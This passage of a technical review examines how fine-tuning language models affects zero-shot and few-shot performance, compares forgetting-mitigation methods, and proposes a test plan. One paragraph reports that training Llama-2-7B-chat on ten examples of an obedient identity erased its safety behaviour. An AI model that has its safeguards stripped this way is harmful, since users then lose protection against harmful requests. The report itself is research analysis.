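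| | EWC | 49.1 | 48.0 | −1.1 | 54.2 |
| | O-LoRA | 37.0 | 29.4 | −7.6 | 37.1 |
| | InsCL | 46.5 | 41.6 | −4.8 | 53.0 |

Demonstrations helped the original model, but after training they lowered the average score with every method and on every sequence.

GP and IP here are averages over six general tasks, rather than the four in Jiang and colleagues' main results. If the six include the original four, subtraction gives the average for the two added tasks. After sentiment training with plain LoRA, that average fell only from 65.1 to 62.0 zero-shot, but from 70.2 to 29.2 few-shot. The differences in IP between methods may therefore depend heavily on these two tasks. It isn't clear which two were added, because Jiang and colleagues name three further datasets: OpenBookQA, Natural Questions and LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word).

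With 190 questions per task, the difference between two six-task averages has a standard error of at most about 2 points. After sentiment training, EWC and plain LoRA differ by 0.3 points in GP, which could easily be chance, and by 11 points in IP, which is too large to attribute to chance. But each row comes from a single training run.

### Penalties on weight change

EWC adds a term to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from their values after the previous task:

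penalty = λ Σ F_i (w_i − w_i,old)²

F_i estimates how important weight i was for earlier tasks. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers, so it is large when a small change to the weight would strongly affect those answers. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Jiang and colleagues used 4,000.

Averaged over the three sequences in the table, EWC and plain LoRA each lowered GP by 3.3 points, but plain LoRA lowered IP by 20.1 points and EWC lowered it by 11.6. A researcher who ran only zero-shot benchmarks would conclude that EWC's penalty did nothing to protect general abilities. EWC also scored 1.2 to 13 points higher than plain LoRA on the trained tasks.

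On the summarization sequence, by contrast, EWC ended below plain LoRA on all three measures. Its GP was 33.5, compared with 47.2 for plain LoRA, its IP was 26.9, compared with 30.9, and its score on the trained tasks was slightly lower, at 17.7 compared with 19.4. Over all four sequences, plain LoRA looks better zero-shot, with GP falling by 3.2 points compared with 6.6 for EWC, but EWC looks better few-shot, with IP falling by 15.6 points compared with 20.9 for plain LoRA.

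The penalty may not be responsible for all of this. Plain LoRA used a separate adapter of rank 8 for each task, whereas EWC kept updating one adapter of rank 40 or 48. The total rank was the same, but the methods differed in whether tasks shared an adapter as well as in the penalty. Training a single adapter of that size without the penalty would separate the two effects.

### Low-rank and orthogonal updates

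In the TRACE experiments, LoRA reduced the few-shot losses compared with full fine-tuning but caused a large drop on zero-shot BoolQ. Jiang and colleagues' baselines all use LoRA, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the low-rank restriction.

O-LoRA adds a further restriction. The matrix A in an adapter determines which directions in the layer's input the adapter responds to. When training on task t, O-LoRA penalizes overlap between the new matrix and those from earlier tasks:

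penalty = λ Σ ‖A_i A_tᵀ‖² (over earlier tasks i)

If the penalty reaches zero, the new adapter responds only to input directions that don't affect the earlier adapters. It can still change the output for an earlier task, because that task's inputs may also vary along those directions.

After the mixed sequence, the model trained with O-LoRA scored 14.9 points lower than the original model on general tasks when the prompt contained demonstrations (IP fell from 54.4 to 39.5). Its zero-shot score on the same tasks (GP) was 50.2, slightly above the original model's 49.9. It also scored 2.6 points higher than plain LoRA on the trained tasks, so the zero-shot results alone would suggest that it had learned them without forgetting.

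On the sentiment and TRACE sequences, O-LoRA did worse than plain LoRA on GP, IP and the trained tasks. Its penalty refers only to earlier adapters and isn't designed to protect general abilities. The first task has no earlier adapters, so O-LoRA starts out as ordinary LoRA. Wang and colleagues, in their work on estimating pretraining gradients, make a similar criticism of orthogonal methods, which they say protect earlier fine-tuning tasks but not what the model learned in pretraining, because the pretraining data and its gradients are unknown. That explains why O-LoRA might fail to help, but not why it did more damage than plain LoRA.

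Wang and colleagues' method, EoupCT, tries to fill the gap by having the original model generate artificial data. A trainable soft prompt steers the model towards data on which training for the new task would do the most damage. EoupCT then searches for updates that improve performance on the new task without changing the model's behaviour on this data. They report that, across six models, average accuracy was 3.5% higher and forgetting 3.7% lower than with the best existing methods.

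GainLoRA tries to switch off a new adapter when the prompt belongs to an earlier task. Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, gave each adapter a small network, called a gate, that reads the prompt and outputs a number a between 0 and 1. The weights then depend on the prompt x:

W = W₀ + Σ a_i(x) B_i A_i

Plain LoRA and O-LoRA in effect set every a to 1. In GainLoRA, the gate for a new task starts at zero for prompts from earlier tasks. During training, GainLoRA removes any part of an update that would change the gate's output on those prompts. To do this, it only has to store a summary of the directions in which the gate's inputs varied, rather than the prompts themselves.

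Liang and Li trained Llama-2-7B on 15 SuperNI tasks in sequence. With O-LoRA, the final average on these tasks was 39.4 and forgetting was 15.8 points. Adding the gates raised the average to 51.1 and reduced forgetting to 5.0. A version without the constraints on the gates averaged 34.5, which is lower than O-LoRA without gates. Developers can normally merge LoRA adapters into the original weights, but not when the adapters' strength depends on the prompt, as it does with the gates. Liang and Li estimate that keeping the adapters separate adds about 0.5% to the computation for Llama-2-7B.

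These scores measure performance on the trained tasks, so they don't show whether GainLoRA preserves general abilities in either setting. The constraints keep the gate closed for prompts from earlier fine-tuning tasks. They don't cover HellaSwag questions, so the gate could open for one, with or without demonstrations.

### Replay of older data

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. Replaying pretraining data would be the most direct way to protect general abilities, but developers of most current models don't release that data. InsCL replays examples from earlier fine-tuning tasks instead. Jiang and colleagues used a small replay memory, of size 30 for the SuperNI sequences and 50 for TRACE.

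For Llama-2-7B-chat, replay again showed a much clearer benefit in the few-shot setting. Averaged over the three sequences in the table, GP fell by 3.1 points with InsCL, about the same as with plain LoRA, but IP fell by 14.3 points, compared with 20.1 for plain LoRA. InsCL also raised scores on the trained tasks by 6.5 points on the mixed sequence and 11.8 on TRACE, but lowered them by 2.1 on the sentiment sequence.

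The few-shot advantage was less consistent in the other two models:

| Model | Sequence | GP: LoRA | GP: InsCL | IP: LoRA | IP: InsCL | Change in trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-chat | Sentiment | 51.9 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 57.3 | +0.4 |
| | Mixed | 48.0 | 49.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 | +8.3 |
| | TRACE | 50.3 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 51.2 | +10.2 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | Sentiment | 48.0 | 40.8 | 53.0 | 49.5 | −2.4 |
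| | Mixed | 49.8 | 42.4 | 51.0 | 52.3 | +1.0 |
| | TRACE | 51.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 50.4 | +11.3 |

For Mistral on the mixed sequence, replay lowered the zero-shot score (GP) by 7.4 points but raised the few-shot score (IP) by 1.3, compared with fine-tuning without replay. Replay would therefore look harmful in a zero-shot test but would seem to make little difference in a few-shot test. With replay, the gain from few-shot examples was nearly 10 points, close to the original model's, but only because GP and IP had both fallen by about 5 points from their original values.

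The replayed examples come from the same kinds of task as the rest of the training data, so they are just as narrow, and they contain no demonstrations. Broader data may protect few-shot performance better, as adding English text did when Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe trained Llama 2 7B on Basque. Jiang and colleagues didn't test replay of general text or of few-shot prompts.

### Controlling the learning rate

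Lowering the learning rate requires no older data or extra parameters. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommended a small fixed rate in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this advice in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* and proposed FINCH, which changes the rate during training.

FINCH comes from a bound on how much a model can forget in one training step. The step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. Under some smoothness assumptions, this can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the length of the step. The gradient in turn can't be much larger than the square root of the current training loss L. Combining the two gives

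forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ η√L + C₂ η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a fixed learning rate, the bound is largest at the start of training, when the model still finds the new data hard to predict. FINCH keeps the main term constant by setting

η = κ / √L

with κ chosen by the developer. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate becomes four times as high. In practice, FINCH uses a moving average of the loss and caps the learning rate at 0.00005.

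Prashant and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks: facts about 200 invented authors, university-level chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting as the average change in score across HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions such as a required length or format. The table gives the results for the invented-authors task and, in the last column, the average over all six combinations of model and task.

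| Method | Qwen: trained task | Qwen: general change | Llama: trained task | Llama: general change | General change, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | | 52.8 | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 | −10.3 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 | −9.9 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 | −6.1 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
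| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss on the trained task. The small fixed learning rate reduced it by 92%. This was partly by design, because Prashant and colleagues picked the highest rate that kept forgetting below 2 points. Models trained at that rate learned much less about the invented authors, and when trained on the other tasks, they scored 5 to 13 points lower on those tasks than models trained with FINCH. FINCH's main advantage over a small fixed rate is therefore that models learn more of the trained task.

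Other methods protected the general scores by ignoring much of the training data. One masks tokens that the model finds hard to predict. On the invented authors, it raised Qwen's general average by 0.6 points, but accuracy on the trained task was 53.8%, compared with 53.5% for the original model. A model can't predict a new author's name or birthplace, so masking those tokens removes most of what there is to learn. Lin, Wang and colleagues also proposed a method that gives hard tokens less weight instead of masking them. It reached 62.5% on the trained task, but the general average fell by 2.5 points.

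The bound doesn't fully explain FINCH's success because it applies to plain gradient descent. Prashant and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each gradient by its recent typical size, so a high loss doesn't produce proportionally larger steps. They acknowledge this difference between the theory and the experiments.

The FINCH results include one score for each general benchmark but not the number of demonstrations in the prompts, so the claim that FINCH prevents forgetting rests on a single, unspecified setting. The loss it avoids probably reflects shorter answers as well as reduced ability. After ordinary training on the invented authors, Qwen's IFEval responses shrank from about 1,720 characters to 570, and shorter responses can violate instructions about length or format.

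FINCH also left some damage that these averages don't show. After training on the invented authors, Qwen's stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right. Its Brier score, which measures the error in that confidence, rose by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

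Evidence from one setting is common for methods of this kind, including ProMoT, although function-vector-guided training and value-matrix tuning have scores in both.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that people or other models wrote. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers, and a reward or a stronger model's assessment determines which ones become more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued in *RL's Razor* (2025) that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning that reaches similar performance on the new task. Many models could solve the new task, and on-policy training tends to find one whose outputs stay close to the original model's.

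The method is less effective on tasks that are far from what the model already knows. Prashant and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of compute and works poorly when the original model gives the right answers a low probability. If a model never produces the correct birthplace for an invented author, there is no correct answer to reinforce. They didn't include on-policy methods in their comparison, so their results don't show how such methods would compare with FINCH.

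Staying close to the original model on the training prompts also doesn't guarantee similar responses to other prompts. If the training prompts contain no demonstrations, a model could keep its usual answers to plain questions but become worse at using demonstrations. The O-LoRA result on the mixed sequence shows that these two outcomes can occur together. On-policy training therefore needs both zero-shot and few-shot tests, as any other method does.

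### Repair after training

Some methods try to undo the damage after unmodified fine-tuning. The simplest is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which Jiang and colleagues did with a ratio of 0.2 after three training sequences. Compared with plain LoRA, averaging raised Llama-2-7B's GP by 2.5 points, its IP by 12.3 and its score on the trained tasks by 1.2. For Llama-3-8B, the gains were 3.4, 5.4 and 2.9 points.

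Averaging appears to restore zero-shot performance more fully than few-shot performance. After the mixed sequence, it brought Llama-2-7B's zero-shot score (GP) to 51.5, above the original 49.9, but its few-shot score (IP) only to 47.2, 7 points below the original. After sentiment training, GP was within about a point of its original value, while IP was still 10 points short.

Averaging did much worse in Prashant and colleagues' experiments. They weighted the two models equally, and general scores fell by an average of 12.6 points, more than after ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because of how they chose the learning rate. For most methods, including averaging, they tried several rates and kept the model that did best on the trained task. Averaging removes part of what a model has learned, so selecting models this way favours a higher learning rate and a larger change before averaging.

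*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights and adds a small side network that corrects the model's internal state just before it produces an output. A gate controls the strength of the correction based on the prompt. The gate is trained to open for general prompts and close for prompts from the trained task, where the fine-tuned model's answers should stay the same.

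Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained another network to generate them. They first made side networks for nine models fine-tuned from the same original model. They then trained the generator to predict each side network from how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on 150 general prompts. Given a model trained on a new task, the generator can produce a side network in under a minute, without any data from that task.

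They tested the repairs on models trained to classify contract clauses, recognize requests to a voice assistant or answer questions that require calculation. These are the averages over 15 general benchmarks:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repair recovered about three quarters of the loss for Qwen and half for Llama. The models kept 99.5% of their average score on the trained tasks. When Tang and colleagues held the gate open for every prompt, the general average rose further, but scores on the trained tasks fell.

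Some of the improvement goes beyond recovering forgotten abilities. The side networks and the generator were trained on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks, or close substitutes for them. Qwen originally scored 51.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the three repaired models scored between 55.7 and 70.4, so the gains above the original score must come from something the repair added. On MMLU, by contrast, the Llama models had fallen from 64.0 to between 23.5 and 33.2, and the repair raised each by only about 5 points or less. Benchmarks not used to train the repair would give a better estimate of how much general ability it restores.

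Tang and colleagues used a standard evaluation program's default number of demonstrations for each benchmark, and they report one score per benchmark. The 93.4% of original general performance that they report for the repaired models therefore does not measure the few-shot gain. The number of demonstrations could matter more for HyperRepair than for other methods, because its gate depends on an average over the whole prompt. Putting five solved examples before a question would change that average and therefore the strength of the correction.

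## What a change in the few-shot gain does and does not show

The few-shot gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, so it can shrink after fine-tuning because the zero-shot score rose, even if the model learns from demonstrations as well as before. When only the few-shot score has changed, the cause may still be the length of the prompt or the form of the answers. Looking at both scores rules out some explanations, but a researcher usually needs another test to choose between the rest.

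### Five patterns on held-out tasks

This table lists the main ways the two scores can change on a held-out task, with the most natural explanation for each, a rival explanation, and a test that can tell them apart:

| Zero-shot score | Few-shot score | Natural reading | Rival reading | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The model has kept its general abilities | Losses on some questions cancel gains on others | Count the answers that changed in each direction |
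| Falls | Falls | The model has lost knowledge | It treats every prompt as its trained task | Retrain briefly on some questions and test on others |
| Falls | Holds | The model no longer recognizes the task from its wording | It recognizes the task but answers in the wrong form, which demonstrations correct | Accept correct answers in any form |
| Holds | Falls | The model has become worse at using demonstrations | Any long prompt disrupts it | Replace the demonstrations with irrelevant text of the same length |
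| Rises | Holds | Fine-tuning taught the model something the demonstrations used to show, such as the answer format | The model improved at the task and also became worse at using demonstrations | Use a task that only the demonstrations reveal |

Real results often combine a loss common to both prompts with an extra few-shot loss. In 10 of Jiang and colleagues' 12 main cases, the zero-shot and few-shot averages both fell, and the few-shot average fell further. The two losses may have different causes, so each needs its own test.

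Individual benchmarks sometimes show one pattern more clearly. After value-matrix tuning, Qwen2.5-3B's STEM accuracy fell almost only in the zero-shot setting. Mistral's few-shot gain on Object Count disappeared after one training sequence, mainly because its zero-shot score rose.

Stable scores are weak evidence about in-context learning if the few-shot gain was close to zero before fine-tuning. A model that did not need the demonstrations on a benchmark could lose the ability to use them without any change in its score.

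### What demonstrations add besides information

Demonstrations can raise a score just by showing the model what kind of answer the scoring program accepts. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, traced a few-shot gain on GSM8K to this effect. Their prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, using mathematical markup, but common evaluation programs took the last number in the response as the answer, so a correct response could be marked wrong if another number followed the box. When they scored the zero-shot responses by the boxed number instead, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores, which were still based on the last number.

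A scoring fault like this can make fine-tuning appear to damage in-context learning. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with either prompt, but the scoring program marks a quarter of its correct zero-shot answers wrong. The model then scores 60% zero-shot and 80% few-shot. Fine-tuning lowers its true accuracy to 75% and teaches it to end with a bare number, which the program reads correctly, so both scores become 75%. The few-shot gain has dropped from 20 points to zero, although the model is only slightly worse at maths and may use demonstrations as well as before.

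Demonstrations also show which labels are allowed and what kind of text to expect. Min and colleagues (2022) suggested that this information accounts for most of the benefit of demonstrations, though Cheng and colleagues point out that the analysis covered only classification tasks. If fine-tuning teaches a model the right label names, or makes it keep using the wrong ones, the few-shot gain can change for reasons that have little to do with learning from examples.

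Prompt length is another confound. If every training prompt contained one short question, a test prompt with five demonstrations is several times longer than anything in the fine-tuning data. The chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's messages from the model's replies, can also affect few-shot scores. A few-shot prompt may put each demonstration in a separate exchange, while each fine-tuning conversation had only one exchange. A model could do badly with that layout whatever the demonstrations contained.

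A researcher can separate these effects by testing each model with four kinds of prompt. Let Z be the score on the plain question, P the score when irrelevant text of the same length and layout comes first, R the score with demonstrations whose answers are random, and F the score with correct demonstrations. Then

F − Z = (P − Z) + (R − P) + (F − R)

P − Z is the effect of length and layout. R − P is mostly the effect of seeing the format, the label names and typical questions, and F − R is the benefit of pairing each question with its correct answer. The split is imperfect because random answers can mislead a model as well as fail to inform it. But if fine-tuning reduces only P − Z, there is no reason to think it has damaged in-context learning.

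Cheng and colleagues used a similar control on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took demonstrations with written-out solutions and shuffled the words or replaced half of the tokens with "XXX". In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with the damaged text. A few-shot maths score for such a model is therefore mainly another measure of how well it solves problems on its own.

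### Trained tasks, floors and ceilings

Successful fine-tuning should reduce the few-shot gain on a trained task, because the weights already hold much of what demonstrations would add. The small or negative gains that Yang and colleagues found on trained tasks therefore don't show whether the model could still learn a different task from a prompt.

A high score leaves little room for improvement on any task. A model that scores 81.6% zero-shot can gain up to 18.4 points from demonstrations, while one that scores 93.2% can gain at most 6.8. (Those were the accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured on a paraphrase test after training on 2,000 and 4,000 examples.)

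Comparing odds instead of percentages can help. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. If demonstrations double the odds, a score of 50% rises to 67%, but a score of 90% rises only to 95%. A gain that shrinks from 17 points to 5 could therefore mean that the zero-shot score is higher and demonstrations still double the odds.

Using odds doesn't solve the problem near chance, where most correct answers are guesses. Llama-2-7B-chat's few-shot score on HellaSwag was already at chance after sentiment training, so it could hardly fall further. If more training had reduced the zero-shot score from 47.4% to 30%, the gain would have changed from −23 points to −6, which would look like a recovery even though the model had become worse.

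### Tasks that only the examples reveal

Ordinary benchmarks often contain enough clues for a model to do the task without learning from the demonstrations. A review followed by the labels "positive" and "negative" is plainly a sentiment question. Replacing the labels with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" removes that clue.

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) used this idea for both training and testing. They further trained Flan-PaLM, a family of instruction-tuned Google models, on 22 classification datasets. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per class, with the real labels replaced by words, numbers or strings of letters from a set of about 30,000. The prompts had no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from the examples.

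They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four demonstrations per class and arbitrary labels that had not appeared in training. These are the average accuracies in percent, with guessing at 42.4%:

| Model | Real labels, with instruction | Real labels, no instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
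| After symbol tuning | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
| 62 billion parameters | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| After symbol tuning | 75.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 60.3 |
| 540 billion parameters | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| After symbol tuning | 84.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.6 |

The smallest model's results show why an ordinary few-shot score can mislead. Before symbol tuning, the model scored 61.6% with real labels but only 44.2% with arbitrary ones, so it was learning very little from how the demonstrations paired texts with labels. After symbol tuning, its score with real labels fell by 7.3 points, while its score with arbitrary labels rose by 8.6. The real-label scores alone would have suggested that the training damaged in-context learning, even though the model had become better at learning from those pairings.

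Symbol tuning trains a model on prompts much like those in the test, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with odd labels. Wei and colleagues therefore also used tasks without any labels, a kind that did not appear in the training data. In one set, the model sees four examples of a rule applied to a list of numbers, such as removing the last item, and must apply it to a new list. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy on these tasks by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 11.1 for the 62-billion one and 3.6 for the largest. On rules for strings of zeros and ones, the improvements were 15.3, 15.3 and 4.7 points.

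Copain, the test in which a model has to infer a rule such as "pick the largest number", works in the same way. A prompt with no examples and no instruction would have no right answer, so there is no zero-shot score to subtract, and the few-shot score measures in-context learning directly. But a model might also score badly because it has become worse at comparing numbers, so a researcher should also test it with the rule stated in words and no examples.

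### Flipped labels

Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training. Every positive review has the label "negative" and every negative one "positive", and the model should continue the reversed pattern. With two labels, a model that always follows the demonstrations scores 100% against the flipped labels, while one that ignores them and classifies every review correctly scores 0%. A score near 50% could come from guessing or from a mixture of the two behaviors.

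Flan-PaLM models scored far below 50% on this test, so they mostly followed the labels' real meanings. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by about 34 points for the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models. The tuned models still did no better than chance on average and clearly succeeded on only some of the datasets.

By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a test in which a reasoning model followed flipped labels closely. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, classified 100 film reviews after seeing 16 examples of each label and no instruction. Its accuracy against the real labels was 98% when all the examples were labelled correctly and 6% when all their labels were flipped.

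Accuracy was 94% with a quarter of the labels flipped, 74% with half and 30% with three quarters. When half are flipped, the labels contain no information about sentiment, so the 74% accuracy shows how strongly the model relies on its own idea of the task. The model's reasoning was longest with three quarters flipped, averaging about 2,400 tokens, compared with about 400 when every label was correct. In one of these longer cases, the model settled on a rule based on whether the text had an even number of e's.

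Running this test before and after fine-tuning would show whether a model has started to ignore demonstrations, but only if the original model followed them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched flipped labels only 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. A model that starts at that level has little of this ability to lose. A model may also ignore flipped labels because it treats them as mistakes, so arbitrary labels and invented rules are better tests of whether it can learn from examples at all.

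### Whether current models still gain from demonstrations

Many newer models gain little from demonstrations, at least in mathematics. After correcting the scoring for every prompt, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations for GSM8K and for MATH, a harder set of problems. The stronger recent models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, mostly did as well or better with no demonstrations. Demonstrations with solutions written by more capable models worked better than the standard ones, but only occasionally beat zero-shot prompting. Older or weaker models, including Llama-2-7B, benefited considerably from demonstrations.

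Llama-2-7B also had the largest few-shot losses in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. A newer model might show a smaller loss on the same benchmarks simply because its few-shot gain was smaller before fine-tuning.

The benefit of demonstrations depends on the task as well as the model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, seven demonstrations raised the original Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 6.5 points on humanities questions but by only 1.1 on STEM questions. Adding demonstrations can also lower accuracy on simple classification tasks. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) found this both for sorting news articles by topic and for natural language inference.

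The evidence conflicts on whether few-shot prompting helps reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found the same in five Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models, where the distilled models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The demonstrations were good solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

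Wang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to copying from the demonstrations. One demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The next problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model reused the sum of 18. Wang and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled the test problem, so copying may have been more common than with a benchmark's usual fixed set.

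The models could still benefit from the examples. GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48% when Wang and colleagues had it compare the two problems, extract a general strategy, and then solve the new problem without the old solution in view. A model with a negative few-shot gain may therefore still be able to learn from examples in ways that the ordinary prompt doesn't bring out.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about few-shot prompting in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. The 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model they tested solved 10% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with no demonstrations, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The difference between one demonstration and five is only four problems and could be chance, but the difference between none and one is 14 problems, which is too large to be chance.

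Part of this gain may come from a poor zero-shot prompt. The Qwen-based models received only "Question:", the problem and "Answer:", which isn't how a chat model normally receives a request. On GSM8K, the smallest of them scored 5.7% with this prompt, 31.3% with five demonstrations, and 32.8% with no demonstrations but the added phrase "Let's think step by step". The Llama-based model's prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead. That model scored 78.2% on GSM8K without demonstrations, and it did worse with demonstrations on four of the six benchmarks.

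The prompt "Let's think step by step" raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 only to 13.3%, far below its scores with demonstrations. The prompt and the demonstrations each cut the number of times the model stopped to reconsider from about 414 per problem to fewer than 10, so ending this repeated reconsidering can't be the whole reason that demonstrations worked better.

Other tests show reasoning models benefiting from examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose from 78.3 without examples to 91.4 with 30. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that large numbers of worked solutions help mainly reasoning-oriented models and have unstable effects on others. It also reports that the order of the examples affected results more as their number grew.

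The few-shot gain is still usable, but only on tasks where the original model has a clear gain under its normal chat template. If the gain starts out negative because the model copies from the demonstrations, fine-tuning that makes the model ignore them would raise the gain to zero, and a loss of in-context learning would look like an improvement. For these models, tasks with arbitrary labels or invented rules are safer measures than a standard mathematics benchmark.

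### Whether a lost score comes back

Brief retraining can show whether knowledge survived fine-tuning, if it doesn't teach the answers again. The recovery test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* met this condition by using invented people. The model learned facts about 100,000 of them, then learned to answer questions about those facts, and then trained on 20,000 new people. The experimenters then retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy recovered almost completely. The retraining questions contained nothing about the birthdays or employers in the test questions, so the recovery shows that those facts were still in the weights.

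Recovery is harder to interpret in a safety example from the same work. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests then brought the score back to about 99%. The old safety behaviour may have survived the first round of training, or the ten refusals may have taught the model to refuse from scratch. The score counts only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also get 100%.

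For any general skill, then, a recovery test needs a control. The useful quantity is

retained ability = recovered score − score of a control model after the same retraining

where the control model never had the skill. If 50 examples raise the fine-tuned model from 10% to 80% and the control only to 30%, much of the skill had probably survived. If the control also reaches 80%, the recovery proves very little. A suitable control is hard to find for a large language model, but an early pretraining checkpoint or a smaller model from the same family can give a rough comparison.

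The amount of retraining also matters. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes are often enough to restore access to knowledge the model still has, whereas lost knowledge requires extensive retraining. The test on invented people used far more examples, but it was a strong test because it kept the test facts out of the retraining data.

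A score that doesn't recover doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of old facts that it had originally answered correctly. Recall collapsed and then recovered during the same training when the new facts paired invented people with random employers, cities and languages, but it declined steadily and never recovered when the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products.

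But in both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. This edit uses none of the old facts, so it can't have taught them again. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, which rules out that any small disturbance would help. Adding function vectors to a fine-tuned model also recovers some of a lost score without retraining.

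A recovered zero-shot score doesn't explain why the few-shot score fell further. To find the cause, a researcher can retrain the model on plain questions and then repeat the few-shot test. If both scores recover, lost access to the task probably caused both losses. If only the zero-shot score recovers, the model has the knowledge and can recognize the task, so the remaining few-shot loss must come from how it handles the longer prompt or the demonstrations.

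### A test plan

These steps combine the tests above to separate lost knowledge, lost recognition of a task from its wording, and lost in-context learning:

1. Choose held-out benchmarks on which the original model scores well above chance and well below 100%, and clearly gains from demonstrations. Use at least 1,000 questions from each.
2. Fix the instruction, chat template and scoring rule for every prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) provides a good model for the demonstrations: ten fixed sets for each task, balanced between the labels where possible, and the same instruction whatever the number of demonstrations.
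3. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the plain question, on the question after irrelevant text, and on the question after demonstrations with random and with correct answers. Add a version with no demonstrations that explains the task and the answer format in full. Save every answer, and check by hand whether the program is misreading some of them.
4. Test both models on an invented rule, once with the rule stated in words and once with examples only.
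5. Retrain the fine-tuned model briefly on plain questions from half of each benchmark, and repeat step 3 on the other half. Give a control model the same retraining.

If fine-tuning has caused only one kind of loss, the results should look roughly like this:

| Test | Lost knowledge | Lost task recognition | Lost in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Question with a full explanation | Falls | Mostly holds | Holds |
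| Question with correct demonstrations | Falls | Mostly holds | Falls |
| Invented rule, stated in words | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Invented rule, examples only | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| Plain question after retraining | Stays low | Recovers | Stays the same |

Suppose the plan produces these scores for one benchmark of 1,000 questions and one invented rule:

| Prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
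|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| After irrelevant text | 59 | 48 | −11 |
| After demonstrations with random answers | 66 | 48 | −18 |
| After demonstrations with correct answers | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Invented rule, stated in words | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| Invented rule, examples only | 80 | 50 | −30 |

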